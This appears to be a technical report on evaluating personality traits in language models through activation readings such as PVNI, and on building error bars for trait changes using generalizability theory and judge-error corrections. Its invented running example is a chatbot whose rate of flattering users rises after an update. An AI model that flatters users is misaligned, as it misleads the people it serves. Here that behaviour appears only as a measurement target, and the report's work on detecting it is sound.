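*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), a score that uses activations to avoid the instability of questionnaires. PVNI collects responses to prompts that promote the trait, prompts that discourage it and neutral prompts. A judge rates the responses to the promoting and discouraging prompts from 0 to 100, and the average scores are $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$.

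The method then averages the activations for each kind of response, giving $\bar{h}_{\text{pos}}$, $\bar{h}_{\text{neg}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{neu}}$, and calculates how far the neutral average lies along the line from discouraging to promoting:

$$c = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{neu}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}}) \cdot (\bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}} \rVert^2}$$

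Any value of $c$ below 0 becomes 0, and any value above 1 becomes 1. The final score is

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{neg}} + c \, (s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$$

For the chatbot in the earlier examples, frank responses average (2, 2), flattering ones (5, 6) and ordinary ones (3, 2). The ordinary average minus the frank average is (1, 0), and the flattering average minus the frank average is (3, 4), so $c$ is 3/25, or 0.12. If the judge gives frank responses an average of 10 and flattering ones 90, the score is 10 + 0.12 × 80 = 19.6. After the update that moved the ordinary average to (4, 4), $c$ is 14/25, or 0.56, and the score is 54.8.

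Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of open-ended answers, using ten sets of prompts for each. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model. For neuroticism in Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard deviation was 18.1 points for the 50-question test, 9.0 for the 120-question test, 2.9 for the judge's ratings and 0.8 for PVNI.

A low standard deviation doesn't show that a method measures anything, since a method that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. A better check is whether models that differ get different scores. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations for two models when the questions varied.

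| Trait | Judge: Qwen | Judge: Llama | PVNI: Qwen | PVNI: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 87.6 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 93.4 ± 0.7 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Neuroticism | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 36.5 ± 0.8 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

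On neuroticism, PVNI's standard deviations are about a third of the judge's, but its gap between the two models is only about a quarter as large (4.4 points against 16.7), so relative to noise it separates them slightly less well than the judge does. On openness, it separates them better than the judge does, because its gap is about three-quarters as large (10.6 points against 13.7) with about half the noise.

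The two methods also disagree about which model is more extraverted and which is more conscientious. The judge scores Qwen's answers about 20 points more extraverted than Llama's, while PVNI scores Llama 8 points higher. Both extraversion results are nearly identical when the instructions vary instead of the questions, so each method is consistent, and at least one must be wrong about the trait. Llama also scores higher on extraversion in both questionnaires, though with large standard deviations. So a vector built from instructions to have a personality may track how the model describes itself more closely than how it ordinarily writes.

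PVNI may still be correct. Llama's ordinary answers score 97.7 for conscientiousness, so close to the judge's maximum that the judge could hardly distinguish them from answers Llama gives when instructed to be conscientious. The activations may still differ between the two, in which case PVNI would be measuring a real difference. Only an outcome that doesn't rely on the judge, such as how often each model finishes a tedious task, could settle this. Ma and colleagues did not test this, and they say their main claim is lower variance across prompts, not absolute accuracy.

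The PVNI paper lists limitations that include correlated trait directions, the risk that even stable estimates capture the trait incompletely, and the possibility that neutral responses don't lie on the line between the two poles. The update that moved the chatbot's average from (3, 2) to (7, −1) illustrates the last limitation. The difference from the frank average is now (5, −3), so $c$ is (15 − 12)/25, which is 0.12 again. PVNI would give 19.6 before and after the update, however many sets of prompts the developer tried.

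A developer could detect this by also reporting what share of the squared distance between the neutral responses and the frank average lies along the vector. That share is 36% before the update (0.36 of 1) and about 1% afterward (0.36 of 34), so after the update almost all of the difference between the chatbot's neutral and frank responses is in a direction that the score doesn't measure.

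## How to put an error bar on a change in a trait

The standard deviations Ma and colleagues reported for PVNI describe how much one model's score varies when the prompts change. A developer who has updated a chatbot needs an interval for the change in score between the two versions, and it should cover every arbitrary choice that could have shifted the result. For a trait reading, these are mainly the test prompts and the extraction recipe.

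### Adding up the variances

Suppose the developer runs both versions on the same $n_P$ prompts and reads the responses with vectors from $n_R$ recipes. Different recipes give readings on different scales, so the developer divides each recipe's readings by their standard deviation across the old version's responses. A change of 1 then means one standard deviation, whichever recipe produced it. Write $d_{pr}$ for the new version's reading minus the old version's, on prompt $p$ with recipe $r$. A simple model is

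$$d_{pr} = \Delta + u_p + w_r + e_{pr}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change over all the prompts and recipes the developer would accept. The term $u_p$ is prompt $p$'s departure from that average, which includes luck in the wording of the sampled responses. The term $w_r$ is recipe $r$'s departure, and $e_{pr}$ is whatever remains. If these are independent, with variances $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the average of all the differences has variance

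$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_P \, n_R}$$

This has the same form as the squared error of a vector built from several instructions and questions, and the last term is usually small. Adding prompts shrinks the first term but not the recipe term, because a recipe contributes the same $w_r$ on every prompt. If a vector partly measures response length and the update made responses longer, the reading will be too high however many prompts are used.

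In this invented example, the average reading rises by 0.30, and the standard deviation of the change is 1.0 across prompts and 0.20 across recipes. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval, which is 1.96 times the square root of the variance without its small last term.

| Sources of error included | 400 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | ±0.10 | ±0.01 |
| Prompts and one recipe | ±0.40 | ±0.39 |
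| Prompts and five recipes | ±0.20 | ±0.18 |
| Five recipes, small-sample correction | ±0.28 | ±0.25 |

With 400 prompts and one recipe, the variance is 1/400 + 0.04 = 0.0425, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √0.0425 = 0.40. A developer who counted only the prompts would report a rise of between 0.20 and 0.40. With the recipe error included, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.70, so the trait might not have risen at all. Using 100 times as many prompts would barely narrow this interval.

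The last row corrects for the fact that the recipe standard deviation was estimated from only five recipes. It replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, which comes from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of recipes. This is somewhat cautious, because the prompt part of the variance is estimated from 400 values. The corrected interval, 0.02 to 0.58, only just excludes zero.

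### Generalizability theory

This division of error comes from generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to replace a single error term with several. Brennan (1992) explains it in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, using an invented writing test in which every person answers the same essay prompts and the same raters mark every essay. A facet is a set of interchangeable conditions, such as the essay prompts or the raters. A first study estimates the variance from each facet and from each combination. To predict the error of a planned test, the investigator divides each variance by the number of conditions the test will use.

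In Brennan's example, people's relative standing varies with the essay prompt (variance 0.15), with the rater (0.04), and for other reasons (0.12). With three prompts and two raters, the error variance for comparing people is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, a standard error of 0.30. With unlimited prompts but only one rater, the standard error would still be 0.20, the square root of 0.04.

Here, model versions take the place of people and recipes take the place of raters. A harsh rater who takes a point off everyone doesn't affect comparisons between people. Likewise, a recipe that gives equally inflated readings for both versions doesn't affect the measured change. So $\sigma_R^2$ includes only the variation between recipes in how much the trait appears to change after the update.

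*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the same theory to benchmarks that a language model scores, using 350,000 judgments. In these benchmarks, asking more questions does not average away the error that comes from the judge. On MT-Bench, a single judge could not reach the conventional reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions.

### Why one recipe can't show its own error

With one recipe, every difference in the data contains the same sum, $\Delta + w_1$. A true change of 0.10 with a recipe error of 0.20 would produce the same data as a true change of 0.50 with a recipe error of −0.20. The spread across prompts can't separate the two, because $w_1$ is the same for every prompt.

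Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". He notes that larger samples and replications normally make a result more credible, but they don't help if every study includes only one condition of the same facet. His example is an essay-scoring company that cites high correlations from many studies, each of which used a single essay prompt. Those studies can't show how much people's scores depend on the prompt. His remedy is a side study, possibly a smaller one, with at least two conditions of the missing facet.

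For a trait reading, the developer could build vectors from ten recipes and compare the two model versions on 50 prompts. Reusing the standard deviation from an earlier update is riskier. All vectors give a change of zero if an update doesn't move the activations, but their results can differ a lot if it moves them far, so a standard deviation from a minor update may be too small for a major one.

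Even several recipes give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between recipes. If the results from five recipes have a standard deviation of 0.20, and their errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.12 to 0.57. Vectors from different recipes have low cosines with each other, so there is no reason to assume the true value is near the lower end.

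The formula also assumes that the recipes are a random sample from those the developer would accept. That is reasonable for extraction questions or rewordings of an instruction, but harder to defend for the choice of layer, because developers don't choose layers at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language model evaluations. Averaging reduces the error from items, prompt variants and repeated runs. The effects of the model, temperature and scoring method shrink only by averaging across designs, and otherwise belong next to the result as a sensitivity check. A developer could therefore average over instruction pairs and questions, and report the change at other layers separately.

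The instruction pairs are the natural place to start, because they accounted for a large share of the variance in accuracy among the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained. But five pairs that one language model wrote in one session may share a slant, which would make the recipe standard deviation too low. Similarly, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after he removed differences in how they used the scale. Recipes written by different people or models would be a better sample.

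### The same update measured from behavior

For a behavioral evaluation, the developer could have a judge label each response as flattering or not and compare the shares. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old version flatters the user on 72 of 400 prompts (18%) and the new one on 96 (24%). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a share $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions is then

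$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

which is 1.9 percentage points for the old version and 2.1 for the new one. For the difference between two separate samples, the standard error is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, or 2.9 points. The rise is therefore 6 points ±5.6, from 0.4 to 11.6.

If both versions answered the same 400 prompts, the developer can do better. Some prompts invite flattery from any chatbot, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. Miller's paired formula is

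$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two versions' results across prompts. Suppose both versions flattered on 50 prompts, only the old one on 22 and only the new one on 46. The correlation is then 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the rise is 6 points ±4.0. The reading example already included this advantage. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1 in each version and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. With separate sets of prompts it would be 1.41, and ±0.10 would become ±0.14.

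Miller gives several other recommendations that apply to both kinds of measurement:

- **Sampling several responses per prompt.** In an example where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four responses per question halve the variance. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions themselves still differ.
- **Leaving the temperature alone.** At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable token, so the randomness disappears, but the differences between questions can grow. In Miller's true-or-false example, the variance between questions triples.
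- **Counting related prompts as groups.** On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after Miller adjusted for the grouping. If the 400 flattery prompts were ten variations on each of 40 topics, and changes within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the prompts-only interval for the reading would grow from ±0.10 to ±0.16.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. To detect a true change $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about $n = 7.85 \, V / \delta^2$ paired prompts, where $V$ is the variance of the paired differences. In the flattery example $V$ is about 0.17, so detecting a change of 3 points would take about 1,500 prompts. With one recipe, the smallest change in the reading that the developer can detect at the same 80% and 5% rates is 2.8 × 0.20 = 0.56, however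 many prompts they write.

All these intervals are for a developer who wants to generalize beyond the 400 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalized accuracy. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, notes that evaluators often don't make clear which one they mean, although the two require different methods. A developer who cared only about these 400 prompts would only need to account for randomness in the responses. The interval would be narrower, but the result would apply only to those prompts.

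### Judge error

Miller's intervals take the label on each response as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what happens when it isn't. Write $\theta$ for the true share of flattering responses, $q_1$ for the share of those that the judge labels flattering (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ for the share of other responses that it labels correctly (its specificity). The expected share that the judge reports is

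$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge is right 90% of the time, both on responses that show the trait and on those that don't, its measured shares of 18% and 24% correspond to true shares of 10% and 17.5%. The judge's mistakes then shrink a true rise of 7.5 points to a measured rise of 6.

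The developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. If people labeled 100 flattering and 100 other responses, the old version's share would be 10% ±8 points, even though the judge had labeled 400 responses. The change would be 7.5 ±5.1 points, which is less uncertain because an error in $q_0$ shifts both versions' shares by about the same amount. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90% reports a share of 30%. In that case, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test prompts.

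The reassuring result for the change depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. Suppose the new version writes more warmly but flatters no more often, and the judge sometimes mistakes warmth for flattery. If the judge's specificity fell from 90% to 83%, the reported share of flattering responses would rise from 18% to 24% with no real change. People should therefore label responses from both versions.

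A judge can also rate each response on a scale, but this may not detect improvements of the size that papers typically report. Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest difference between two systems that he could distinguish from noise was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of the improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28. The problem was smaller when he used only the six current-generation judges, and a single judge could then reach a reliability of 0.8 on three of the four sets of questions.

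Asking judges which of two responses was better almost eliminated the disagreement between them. The developer could show a judge both versions' responses to a prompt and ask which is more flattering. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because in Anand's data a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Anand's judges rated general quality, and judges may disagree more about flattery.

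### Wording

The wording of the prompts and of the judge's instructions also affects a behavioral evaluation, much as the recipe affects a reading. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the researchers paraphrased them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judge prompts with the same meaning, running each 20 times on ten questions. The wording changed how often the judge contradicted itself and, on several questions, changed the majority verdict.

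Prompt wording may have a smaller effect in free text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, such as requiring an exact match to the expected answer. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers. Flattery evaluations usually rely on such judges, so the paraphrase result may overstate how much wording affects them.

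The developer can measure the wording effect and add it to the sum. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates sampling spread from wording spread by querying each model with ten random seeds and, at temperature zero, with 30 variants of the prompt. Suppose that rewording the flattery evaluation changes the measured rise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The paired interval for a single wording then grows from ±4.0 to ±7.1. Averaging over five wordings narrows it to ±4.8, or ±6.8 with the small-sample correction. With that correction, the interval around the 6-point rise in this example would just include zero. The behavioral evaluation therefore also needs several versions before its interval is complete.

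### Turning a reading into a rate

The reading rose by 0.30 standard deviations and the flattery rate by 6 percentage points, but the two results are hard to compare. The interval for the reading accounts for variation across prompts and recipes, but not for a confound that every recipe picks up or a constant offset in the new version's activations. The interval for the rate doesn't account for mistakes in the judge's labels unless the developer corrects for them. Neither interval accounts for differences between the test prompts and what real users ask. To learn what a rise of 0.30 means for users, a developer has to calibrate the reading against behavior.

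One approach is to use the reading as a judge that labels each response flattering or frank. In the report's original chatbot example, readings averaged 2.8 for frank responses and 7.8 for flattering ones, with a standard deviation of 1.97. If the developer labels every response above the midpoint, 5.3, as flattering, and the readings follow bell curves, the cutoff catches about 90% of flattering responses and wrongly flags about 10% of frank ones. The formula from Lee and colleagues then applies directly, and the same human labels can supply the error rates. But an offset can cause a large error. If the update raised every reading by 0.5, the share above the cutoff would rise from 18% to 23% while the true share stayed at 10%.

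The developer could also collect many chatbot versions, measure the average reading and the flattery rate for each, and fit a line. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, which sounds strong. The standard deviation of the rates around the line is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

of their original standard deviation. If flattery rates vary across the versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, knowing the reading reduces this to 6.

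If the average readings have a standard deviation of 0.40 across versions, the slope of the line is 0.8 × 10/0.40, or 20 points per unit, so a rise of 0.30 predicts a rise of 6 points in the rate. If the two versions' departures from the line are unrelated, the difference between those departures has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or 8.5 points, and the prediction is 6 points ±17. Counting flattering responses directly gave an error bar of ±4.0 points.

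That comparison understates the reading's accuracy if versions of one chatbot tend to depart from the line in the same direction. If their departures have a correlation of 0.8, the prediction improves to about ±7.4. To find out whether they do, the developer should calibrate changes between successive versions as well as levels across unrelated chatbots. This takes more data than most developers have. A correlation of 0.8 from 20 versions has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, so the remaining standard deviation could be from 40% to 83% of the original.

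Calibrating on individual responses is easier, since one version can supply hundreds, but a correlation of 0.8 across responses does not answer the question either. Errors that vary from response to response average out, and over 400 prompts they would leave a standard error of only 0.6/√400 = 0.03 of the original standard deviation. An error that affects every response from the new version does not average out, and calibrating on the old version alone can't detect it.

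### What a report should state

Few papers include enough information to work out such an interval. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether an evaluation had been run more than once. Tan and colleagues suspect that the lack of error bars in earlier work on steering vectors led to over-optimistic claims.

The report should list every recipe the developer tried and the change each one gave, not only the best one. If the measured change varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 0.20 and the trait hasn't changed, the highest of five recipes will show a rise of about 0.23 on average. Giving all five values also lets readers calculate the recipe standard deviation themselves. For the behavioral evaluation, the report should list the judges, their prompts and the number of repeated runs. The developer should also check that repeated runs produce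 new judgments, because Anand found that his service had initially returned a stored copy for 99.8% of repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Random-direction controls show whether the change is specific to the trait. An update moves activations in many directions, so some change will appear along an arbitrary vector too. The developer can draw 1,000 random vectors, measure the change along each in the same standardized units, and report where the trait vector falls among them. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 23% of them will be larger than 0.30 in either direction, so a change of 0.30 along the trait vector is unremarkable. Kocielnik and colleagues used a control of this kind for steering. A harder control for readings is to shuffle the labels in the contrastive pairs and extract new vectors, because the new vectors reflect how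 responses actually differ.

The developer should not use the comparison prompts to build the vector or to choose the layer, recipe or judge, because reusing them would make the interval too narrow. The report should also give the number of prompts and, if they come in groups, the number of groups.

Finally, the developer should report a behavioral result for the same prompts and, ideally, the same responses. Paired data let readers see the change in the flattery rate with its interval, and whether the reading rose on the prompts where the chatbot began to flatter. In the invented evaluation, the most informative prompts are the 46 where only the new version flattered and the 22 where only the old one did. If the reading rose about as much on the 22 as on the 46, the vector isn't tracking the flattery that the judge found.
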